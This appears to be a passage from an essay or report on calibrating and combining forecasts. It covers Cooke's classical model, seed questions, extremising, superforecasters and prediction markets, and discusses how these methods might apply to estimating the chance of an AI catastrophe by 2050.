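Experts give three numbers for each question, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert whose 95th percentile for the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals next year is 40 thinks there is a 5% chance of more than 40. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

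Once the answers to N seed questions are in, the organisers work out the shares s that actually fell in each bin. They measure the gap between s and p with

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. (An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.) If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, three because the fourth share is whatever the others leave. The calibration score is the p-value, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, do at least as badly as this one did.

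Suppose that two experts each answer ten seed questions. For expert A, the numbers of true values in the four bins are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Then

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044,

so 2N·I is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. For expert B the numbers are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which means that eight of the ten true values fell outside a range that should have held nine of them. Here

I = 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45) = 1.363,

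so 2N·I is 27.3 and the score is about 0.000005. The table adds some intermediate cases.

| True values in the four bins | Calibration score | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (expert A) | 0.83 | Ranges about right |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | Ranges perhaps a little wide |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | Ranges probably too narrow |
| 0, 1, 9, 0 | 0.02 | Ranges wide enough, but middle estimates too low |
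| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | Ranges too narrow |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 (expert B) | 0.000005 | Ranges far too narrow |

Expert A's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions, because a perfect score would require a fractional number of true values in each bin. The score ignores how far off an answer was, so a true value just above the 95th percentile counts the same as one a hundred times higher. Distance is hard to include because, as Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the questions on one panel often have different units, and there is no sensible way to add an error in bacteria to an error in micrograms per litre.

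### From scores to weights

An expert could get a respectable calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that an expert's kth bin covers, the expert's information on that question is

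Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

and the information score is the average over the seed questions.

Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100, A's percentiles are 20, 50 and 80, and B's are 40, 50 and 60. A's information is then 0.23 and B's is 1.15. Suppose these are also their averages over the ten questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. For A this is 0.83 × 0.23, or about 0.19. For B it is 0.000005 × 1.15, or about 0.000006. B's ranges are a third as wide as A's, which gives B five times the information score, yet A gets roughly 30,000 times the weight. Cooke and Goossens intend this result. Calibration scores on a panel differ by factors of thousands, while information scores differ by a factor of only a few, so information matters only between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

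Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke proved that with some cut-off in place, experts who answer many questions can expect the most weight if they state what they really believe. The proof doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, so the organisers treat the weighted combination as another expert, score it on the seeds, and choose the cut-off that gives it the highest product of calibration and information.

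The organisers then average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. If A gives a 30% chance that card payments will be down for more than ten days in total over the next five years, and B gives 2%, equal weights produce 16% and the classical model produces 30%.

Averaging experts' distributions can give a different result from averaging their percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high answers pulled it up. When the organisers averaged the whole distributions, those answers only lengthened the upper tail, and the median was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

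Averaging percentiles also tends to make ranges too narrow. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which neither of them believes. Colson and Cooke report that percentiles averaged this way failed a calibration test at the 5% level on 18 of 33 panels. An IDEA panel that averages its experts' lower and upper bounds separately runs the same risk.

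### What the tests found

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects ranging from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to option trading. They compared three ways of getting an answer from each panel: the classical model's weights, equal weights, and the single best expert. The classical model's combination had the highest product of calibration and information in 27 panels. In another 15, it put all its weight on the best expert, so the two answers were identical. Equal weights scored highest in one panel.

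These are in-sample results, meaning the organisers scored the weights on the same questions they used to set them. A method that picks whoever did best on ten questions will look good on those ten questions even if the differences between experts were pure luck.

Nobody can look up the answers to a panel's target questions, so Colson and Cooke tested performance weights by cross-validation on the seed questions. They set the weights using about 80% of a panel's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for a panel with ten seeds). On 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, performance weights beat equal weights on 26, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The product of calibration and information was on average 1.44 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis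 to 49 panels and 530 experts, performance weights beat equal weights on 42 panels, and the average ratio was 1.63.

Performance weights did better because they were more informative, not because they were better calibrated. On the 33 panels, their information score was about double that of equal weights, which corresponds roughly to a 90% range half as wide. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score over the 49 panels was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither combination looks bad, but equal weights were if anything slightly better.

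In these studies, averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights was usually enough to get calibration, and weighting experts by their answers to seed questions gave more precise estimates with little loss of calibration. Cooke and Goossens themselves see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the combination's own calibration is acceptable. In seven of their 45 panels, however, the equal-weight combination had an unacceptable calibration score of 0.05 or less, and the organisers would not have known this without seed questions.

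Individual experts did much worse than either combination. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that only 133 of 516 experts scored above 0.05, although most panels had one or two who did. A government that relies on a single eminent specialist will usually get a range that is too narrow.

Performance weights made less difference to middle estimates than to ranges. Cooke and colleagues found that the plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of the equal-weight combination of distributions. These figures imply that equal weighting's typical error was only about 13% larger than performance weighting's, so most of the gain came from asking for ranges. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that organisers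 should never average experts' single-number forecasts, because the errors include outliers so extreme that recruiting more experts can make the average worse. Recruiting more experts does improve a combination of distributions.

### Whether the differences between experts are real

Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts really are better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's answers to each question among imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of the real experts' answers. They made 1,000 scrambled versions of each of the 49 panels this way. If the differences between real experts were only luck, about 2.5 of the 49 real panels should have an average calibration score in the top 5% of their scrambled versions, but 20 did.

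This is strong evidence that skill at giving ranges persists from one seed question to the next, though the results suggest that on about a fifth of the panels the experts may have differed only by luck. Even where experts do differ in skill, ten questions may measure the differences too roughly for the weights to be useful. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to treat rejecting the luck hypothesis as rejecting the view that equal weights are at least as good.

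Bolger and Rowe raised this kind of objection in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015). They doubted that anyone could build a reliable and valid measure of expertise, so they expected little benefit from unequal weights. Scrambling partly answers this, because it shows that the tests do measure something. But a perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such experts could easily score 0.8 and 0.1, which would give one eight times the other's weight even though they are equally well calibrated.

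Calleo (2026) simulated a panel with eight experts and 20 seed questions in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, and found that the results depended heavily on how the organisers used the experts' scores. Weighting experts by score without a cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. With the cut-off chosen in the standard way, one or two experts received nearly all the weight, and the results ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. Relying on so few experts seems to lose much of the benefit of having a panel.

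### The argument over cross-validation

According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen was the first to ask, in 2008, whether the classical model's advantage would hold on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better on 9 of the 14 panels he tried, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng repeated his test with 28 panels and found a significant advantage, then with 40 panels and found no significant advantage.

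Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and they use a coin to show why. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combination gives heads 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combination gives tails only a 32% chance. If a head is left out instead, heads gets only 32%, so the combination always underestimates the chance of the result that was left out.

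The example is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on an equal number of heads and tails. After seven heads and three tails, leaving one toss out makes the weights look better than they would perform on further tosses of a fair coin. Averaged over all the sequences a fair coin could produce, this bias and the one in the example cancel out. The other complaint is stronger. Dropping a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, so the weights tested may differ a good deal from those the panel would use.

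Critics also object that the calibration score is not by itself a proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest answers, as the Brier score does. Cooke replies that adding up Brier scores question by question can hide miscalibration. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. That is true, but if the coin always lands heads, a rival who notices this would get a much better Brier score, so the two would still be ranked correctly.

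The evidence favours performance weights by a moderate margin. Cooke wrote or co-wrote most of the favourable studies, but he has published the data, and performance weights did better in 42 of 49 panels, which is hard to attribute to chance.

### When seed questions share a cause

The calibration score assumes that seed questions are independent. Suppose a panel's seeds are the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, and attacks surge everywhere that year. A calibrated expert will find most of the true values in the top two bins and get a very poor score, even though the surge was a single surprise. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test at the 5% level rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when the questions were strongly related.

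For three real panels, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and growth, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. On the political violence panel, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, and the standard procedure gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Correcting for causes the questions shared raised that expert's score to about 0.05, while the other 14 still looked poorly calibrated. The 0.05 figure depends on how one models the connections between questions.

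The correction helps interpret the scores, but it didn't improve forecasts in the simulations. A test that is too harsh on every expert still tends to give the worst ones the least weight. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. If every pair of seed questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions.

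### Sea level in 2200

Volcanologists and engineers can often check their forecasts within a few years, but researchers have also used the classical model for questions that nobody on the panel will live to see answered. The best-known example is *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019). The target questions were about how much the melting of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level. For a world 5°C warmer, the panel's 95th percentile for the contribution by 2200 was 7.5 metres. Bamber and colleagues advised planners to consider scenarios in which the total rise exceeds two metres this century.

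The main reason for the study was to estimate the upper percentile. People planning a coastal city's defences have to worry about the worst few per cent of outcomes. Co-author Willy Aspinall warned in a University of Bristol statement that looking only at the "likely" range gives a poor idea of the true risk. People concerned with AI catastrophe care about the tail for the same reason.

Cooke and colleagues used this panel to show how unstable the weights can be. It had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and there are 560 ways to leave out three of the questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these versions, and seven of those eight received no weight in some versions and all of it in others. So with slightly different seed questions, the forecast for 2200 could have come from a different expert. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method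 but not any particular set of weights.

The seed questions were at least about the right subject. Glaciologists have measurements of ice sheets and physical theories that connect the past to the future, so it is reasonable to think that someone who knows how uncertain the measurements are will also be better at judging the next two centuries. But nobody can check this assumption until most of that time has passed.

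### What seed questions for AI would look like

No published study appears to have used the classical model to weight a panel of human experts on AI risk. Murray and colleagues' cybersecurity panels followed the IDEA protocol, apparently without weighting experts by their answers to seed questions. Jackson and colleagues describe calibrating experts against known outcomes as a key unresolved challenge for AI risk modelling.

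The closest applications use language models as the experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) describes a system for combining several models' answers using Cooke-style weights. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. They helped most when a model was good at some subjects and bad at others, because they could vary by subject. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also uses language models as panellists, to estimate risks, but its structure comes from the Delphi method.

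Suitable seed questions for people are fairly easy to think of. The organisers of the payments panel could ask how long last year's longest outage lasted in each of ten countries, or what share of a country's banks use the largest supplier. They could also ask what fraction of simulated attacks an AI system completed in a test with unpublished results, or how many security incidents a company will report next quarter. The experts don't know the answers to these questions but should be able to put sensible ranges on them.

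Accuracy on such questions may not predict accuracy about catastrophe. Cooke and Goossens suggest asking the people commissioning the study whether they would want an expert who did badly on the seed questions to have as much influence on the target questions as one who did well. General-knowledge questions fail this test, because performance on them doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. Questions from the right field can also fail. On a panel about space debris, the seed questions asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly history and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers fluctuated, so Cooke and Goossens judged the seeds a failure.

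A panel on Dutch sea defences offers a more hopeful model. The experts judged how far a computer model's predictions of water levels would be from the measured levels. The seed questions covered water about two metres above the baseline, where measurements existed, and the target questions covered water above three and a half metres, where there were none. An AI panel could use questions about small cyberattacks as seeds for questions about large ones. This works if a large attack is a bigger version of a small one. It works less well for the loss of control of an AI system, where the main disagreement is about whether something that has never happened on any scale would happen at all. Forecasters' records give some evidence on whether accuracy on near-term AI questions carries over to distant ones.

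The answers to seed questions about AI would also be especially likely to share a cause. If AI systems improve faster than experts expect, then test results, company revenues and the number of AI-assisted attacks may all be higher than expected. Twenty seed questions from the same year might therefore amount to one question about the pace of progress. The classical model could then give almost all the weight to whoever happened to expect the fastest progress, and that person's estimate of catastrophe would become the panel's. On the payments panel, that estimate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Organisers could make it harder for one expert to dominate by spreading the seed questions over several years and subjects, and by dropping the cut-off.

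Seed questions also provide little evidence about how well experts estimate the chance of rare catastrophes. With 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should see about one true value above their 95th percentile, which is little evidence about the tail. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe corresponds to roughly the 99.9th percentile, and an expert would need to answer about a thousand seed questions to expect even one true value beyond that point. The seed questions could therefore show that an expert's ranges are generally too narrow, but not whether an estimate of 0.1% should be 1%.

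Finding good seeds also takes a lot of time. Most studies in the Delft database took one to three months of work, and Cooke and colleagues report that on the ice-sheet panel, agreeing on the best set of seed questions took longer than writing them. Cooke and Goossens advise organisers to give up on this kind of consensus if no relevant seeds exist, and to choose another aim, such as surveying what experts believe.

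## The case for proven forecasters and prediction markets

In a forecasting tournament, every question is a seed question, because forecasters spend months or years predicting real events and the organisers score them as the outcomes arrive. Nobody has to decide in advance who counts as an expert. In a prediction market, anyone who thinks the current estimate is wrong can bet against it. People who are usually right end up with more money to bet, which gives their views more weight without organisers having to set the weights.

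### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, a group of researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere, won. They recruited volunteers through alumni associations, professional societies and science blogs, and required only that volunteers have a bachelor's degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Volunteers could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed, and each volunteer's score was an average over days and questions.

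*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments from the tournament's first two years. Some volunteers received 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them, for example, to ask how often similar events had happened. Some worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of everyone else's forecasts, and some worked in online teams that shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year, the researchers took the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them into five teams of 12.

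The table shows average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues added together the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so the table gives half their figures. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
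| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last week. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30%.

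The superforecasters, picked as the best 60 of some two thousand people, did not get worse as a group the following year, even though a group picked this way would be expected to include many who were merely lucky. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It is harder to say how much of their lead came from selection, because the researchers moved all 60 into elite teams, leaving no equally good forecasters working alone to compare them with.

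Superforecasters also worked much harder than everyone else, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Following the news closely is a skill, but it helps much more with a question that closes in three months than with a single estimate about 2050. Frequent updating can't explain the whole gap, though, since superforecasters were well ahead in the first week, before they'd had much time to update.

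Their lead came largely from better discrimination, although they were also better calibrated. Most of the volunteers were fairly well calibrated except when they claimed to be certain. Of their 100% forecasts in the first fifth of the time a question was open, only about 70% were right. Mellers and colleagues blame a failure to update.

Members of superforecaster teams, like members of Delphi panels, can see each other's forecasts, argue about the reasons and revise. The teams differ in that organisers choose members for their accuracy and score everyone, and members revise whenever there is news instead of when a new round begins.

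The tournament included something close to numbers-only feedback. Volunteers who worked alone but could see other people's forecasts scored better than those who couldn't. These scores are for individuals, so they don't show whether feedback improved the group's average forecast. On the payments panel, individuals also improved, with their average error falling by two-thirds when everyone moved halfway to the mean, but the panel's mean was no better than before.

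### Pooling the forecasts

The project used an algorithm to combine its forecasters' probabilities. The algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then "extremised" the result by pushing it away from 50%.

The reason for extremising is that forecasters often know different things. Suppose two people each start at 50% for some event, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone who had both pieces should say about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%.

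Forecasters usually do this calculation in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A common formula for the pooled probability P is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a × (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

When a is 1, this is a plain average of the log-odds, and a larger a extremises it. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derives a pooling formula of this kind with one adjustable parameter and tests it on data from more than 1,300 experts. *Extremizing with the logistic model* mentions a theoretical argument for a value of about 1.7, and the Good Judgment Project has used 2. When a is 2, two forecasts of 70% become 84%, which is the right answer in the example.

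Extremising made the payments panel's estimate far worse. The panel's first answers were 2, 4, 8, 20 and 40%, which have log-odds of −3.89, −3.18, −2.44, −1.39 and −0.41. These average −2.26, or a probability of 9.4%. Extremising by doubling that average gives −4.52, or 1.1%, whereas the panel's plain mean was 14.8% and the best-informed answer was 20%.

Extremising fails for rare disasters because the formula assumes that people without evidence would start at 50%, when they should start much lower. Suppose two people would each say 1% without evidence, and each finds separate evidence that justifies 5%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 22%, but the formula, with a set to 2, gives 0.3%. Tournament organisers can check whether extremising helps on past questions, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes to check it on. A panel on AI catastrophe should probably leave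 this step out.

Leaving out extremising reduces accuracy only slightly, even on ordinary questions. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, added the steps one at a time to forecasts on 113 geopolitical questions. On the scale of the table above, the plain average scored 0.142. Using only the most recent fifth of the forecasts lowered the score to 0.125, and then weighting people by their records lowered it to 0.109. Extremising lowered it further to 0.105, which accounted for about a tenth of the total improvement.

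Averaging log-odds also has a logical flaw, even without extremising. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log-odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5% instead of 100%. Averaging their probabilities gives each event a third.

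### How a price becomes a probability

The usual contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 10 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 15% chance expects to make 5 cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 4% expects to make 6 cents by selling, which amounts to paying 90 cents for the opposite contract. Trading stops when nobody wants to bet more at the current price, and that price is the market's estimate.

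Traders don't have to explain themselves or agree with anyone. They also gain nothing by copying the market's probability, since they can't expect to profit from a bet at that price. In theory, people trade only when they think they know something the price doesn't yet reflect. Attempts to manipulate a price usually fail because they give other traders an easy profit, although researchers have reported some successful manipulation of an election market.

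A price can still differ from the average belief. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, set out a standard model in which traders have limited budgets and bet everything on whichever side looks profitable. Suppose the five payments panellists have $100 each and the price settles at 20 cents. At that price, the panellist who believes 40% buys 500 contracts, and the three with the lowest estimates buy 375 of the opposite contracts at 80 cents. The payments tester, who believes 20% and so expects no profit from either side, can buy the remaining 125.

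The market price matches the tester's estimate only by coincidence. If the tester had believed 10%, the price would still be 20 cents. When an event looks unlikely, a few dollars buy a lot of contracts, so one enthusiastic buyer can outweigh several sceptics. In a different standard model, with more cautious traders, the price is the mean of their beliefs, here 14.8%.

### Markets against panels and polls

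Few experiments have compared markets directly with Delphi panels. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, 11 for each method. The groups answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. For example, they estimated the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. Members of the Delphi groups had two rounds and could see each other's numbers and comments. Members of the nominal groups estimated alone, talked, and estimated alone again, much as in the IDEA protocol. The market groups traded with play money.

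| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 |

The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only one of the three structured methods that significantly beat its members' first-round average. But the comparison was a weak test of markets, because most groups had only four to six people and nobody was likely to have special knowledge of almanac questions worth betting on. The students also couldn't explain their trades, and they rated the market the hardest method to use.

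The Good Judgment Project ran a much larger comparison, reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017). It randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or to "prediction polls", in which people stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and received Brier scores. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the polls' plain average. Team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and adjusted the result. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10 to 20%. Superforecasters weren't in the comparison, so they can't explain the polls' advantage.

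The polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long questions, which is encouraging for forecasting distent events, although these questions lasted only months. Atanasov suggests that traders make large bets at the wrong times because they are bad at judging when they know more than others. He also says nobody knows whether thousands of traders betting real money would have done better.

Dana and colleagues compared market prices with probabilities stated by the same 535 traders, who had to give one before every bet. Market prices scored 0.114 on the 113 questions and the fully pooled probabilities scored 0.105, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining the two was significantly better than using prices alone, so the traders evidently knew things they hadn't revealed through their bets. However, the traders could see the market price when they stated their probabilities,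 so the experiment doesn't show that polls would do as well without a market.

These experiments suggest that tracking forecasters' accuracy matters more than having them bet. A market beats a plain average of opinions because it gives successful traders more influence, and a poll that weights people by their records can do this at least as well. In an ordinary Delphi panel on AI risk, the experts don't bet and nobody scores their forecasts.

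### Betting on 2050

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2050, and it trades at 3 cents. A trader who thinks this is much too high can sell, but she has to put up 97 cents for 24 years to gain 3 cents, a return of about 0.13% a year. In a savings account paying 4%, her 97 cents would grow to about $2.49 over the same period. She therefore has no financial reason to correct the price, even if she is certain it is wrong.

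In Page and Clemen's model, a buyer and a seller together put up $1 now for a contract that pays $1 later. If both could have earned interest elsewhere and plan to hold until the end, a bet makes sense only if their probabilities differ by at least b − 1, where b is what $1 would have grown to with interest. At 4% interest, a one-year contract requires a gap of 4 percentage points. A 24-year contract requires a gap of 156 points, which is impossible. Beyond about 18 years, no price would attract both someone certain of catastrophe and someone certain of safety. Traders can sell before 2050, but then they are mostly betting on what other traders will pay.

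Bets on extinction also have the problem that nobody would be alive to collect the winnings, which no interest rate can fix. Someone who believes that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone has no financial reason to pay even 3 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. A buyer betting on a lesser catastrophe can benefit only if the exchange, the courts and the dollar all survive it.

These distortions show up in real prices over horizons much shorter than 24 years. Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former exchange, all lasting a month or more. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. On political questions, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was worse for contracts with more than 100 days left.

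*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes an even clearer case. For months, traders on the exchange Polymarket could spend about 96 cents on a contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. Few of them can have thought the Second Coming had a 4% chance, but they weren't willing to lock up their money for most of a year for much less than a 4% return.

Gebele and Matthes treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait until payout. They estimated the discount from contracts that were nearly certain to pay. Correcting for it removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for such contracts to be cheaper the longer they had to run. The correction is useful for ordinary questions but too rough for rare disasters such as AI catastrophe, where much of the argument is about differences of around one percentage point. The 96-cent contract, which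 pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, implies a zero chance of the event if the right discount factor is 0.96 and a 1% chance if it is 0.97.

### Repairs, and the markets that exist

The obvious fix is to pay interest on the stakes. Kalshi, the other large exchange, began doing this in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025, paying 4% on selected long-dated contracts. Too few long contracts have finished since then to show whether it works. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulated the policy with language models as traders. In the simulation, lengthening a contract from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, much less than Page and Clemen found in real markets. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the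 market from 17% to 62%.

The result is promising for two-year questions, but incentives are still a problem for questions about 2050. With full interest, our seller no longer loses by correcting the 3-cent price, but she still earns only 3 cents for trusting her money for 24 years to an exchange such as Kalshi, which has only existed since 2021.

Exchanges could instead offer short contracts and renew them. People trade these, even on catastrophes. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. The price jumped to 19 cents after an outbreak on a cruise ship and then fell to 5, with about $14 million traded. But we can infer little about later years from a one-year price. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 2.4% over 24 years,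 and few people who worry about AI expect the risk to stay steady.

Exchanges could also offer conditional contracts. For example, traders might bet on whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will cost more than $1 billion by 2028 if a licensing law passes, and get their money back if the law fails. Comparing this contract's price with that of a matching contract for the case where the law fails would give some idea of the law's effect. The comparison could mislead, though, because governments may be more likely to pass such a law when attacks already look likely. Some proposed bets would settle without waiting for the outcome.

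So far, little of this exists for AI. A former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus reviewed Kalshi and Polymarket in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). He found a few dozen AI markets with $25 million in total trades, about a sixth of what people had bet on whether the United States would ban TikTok. Most of these markets were on which company would have the top model on a certain date. People had made little use of conditional markets on any subject. Roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading was on sport.

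Manifold uses play money and lets anyone create a market, so it has questions about extinction. *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* runs until 2100 and had attracted only a few hundred units of play money by May 2026. Its main rule is to pay out on the organisation most responsible, so the prices of the listed options should add up to about 100%, but they added up to more than 300%. Traders with real money at stake would have corrected that quickly. Manifold's *AI singularity props* covers nearer-term questions. Its traders gave an 8% chance that the US and China would agree before 2027 to restrict AI research because of extinction risk.

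Markets with little trading can also fail to predict imminent disasters. In its early days Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid-19, with average trading of about $8,000. According to Asterisk, one contract on whether German cases would pass a high threshold in late December 2021 stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it ended up paying out.

### Short records and long questions

Superforecasters don't need to lock up money, so the problem with long bets doesn't affect them directly. But their reputation rests on short questions. The questions Mellers and colleagues studied stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418 days. The year 2050 is about twenty times as far away as the end of that longest question was when it opened. The forecasters also got their scores within months and could learn from them, which nobody forecasting 2050 can do.

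The questions were also about familiar kinds of events. In September 2011 the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, because roughly that share of earlier four-month periods had included such a clash, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained individuals. One miss is weak evidence against their forecasting, since events with a 20% chance do happen. Their method matters more for AI, because they got the 20% by counting earlier clashes and there are no earlier AI catastrophes to count.

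Defenders reply that good forecasters succeed because of general habits. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. In AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) mentions their open-mindedness, ease with numbers and careful updating, and concludes that these habits probably carry over to forecasting technology. This is plausible, but the same report puts past performance "in the same broad domain" first in its list of factors associated with success. A good record on elections and border disputes is therefore weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AI than a good record on AI would be.

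Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that human judgment has the edge over AI systems where data are sparse. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company objects to claims that AI systems will soon overtake superforecasters on a public benchmark. It points out that most of the benchmark questions resolved so far are short-range and rich in data, while the longer-range ones that depend on judgment are still pending. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the superforecasters' record.

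A better argument for superforecasters is that most domain experts on an AI panel have no forecasting record of any length, so choosing the experts instead means trusting that their knowledge of AI makes up for it. For questions that resolve within a year or so, the tournament results are a good reason to prefer people with a record, or at least to score the experts' forecasts. For a catastrophe by 2050, the choice depends on whether skill on short-range questions carries over to forecasts decades ahead. Superforecasters' early predictions about AI, some of which can now be checked, are better evidence of that than their record on elections.

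## The case that no method can yet calibrate estimates of AI catastrophe

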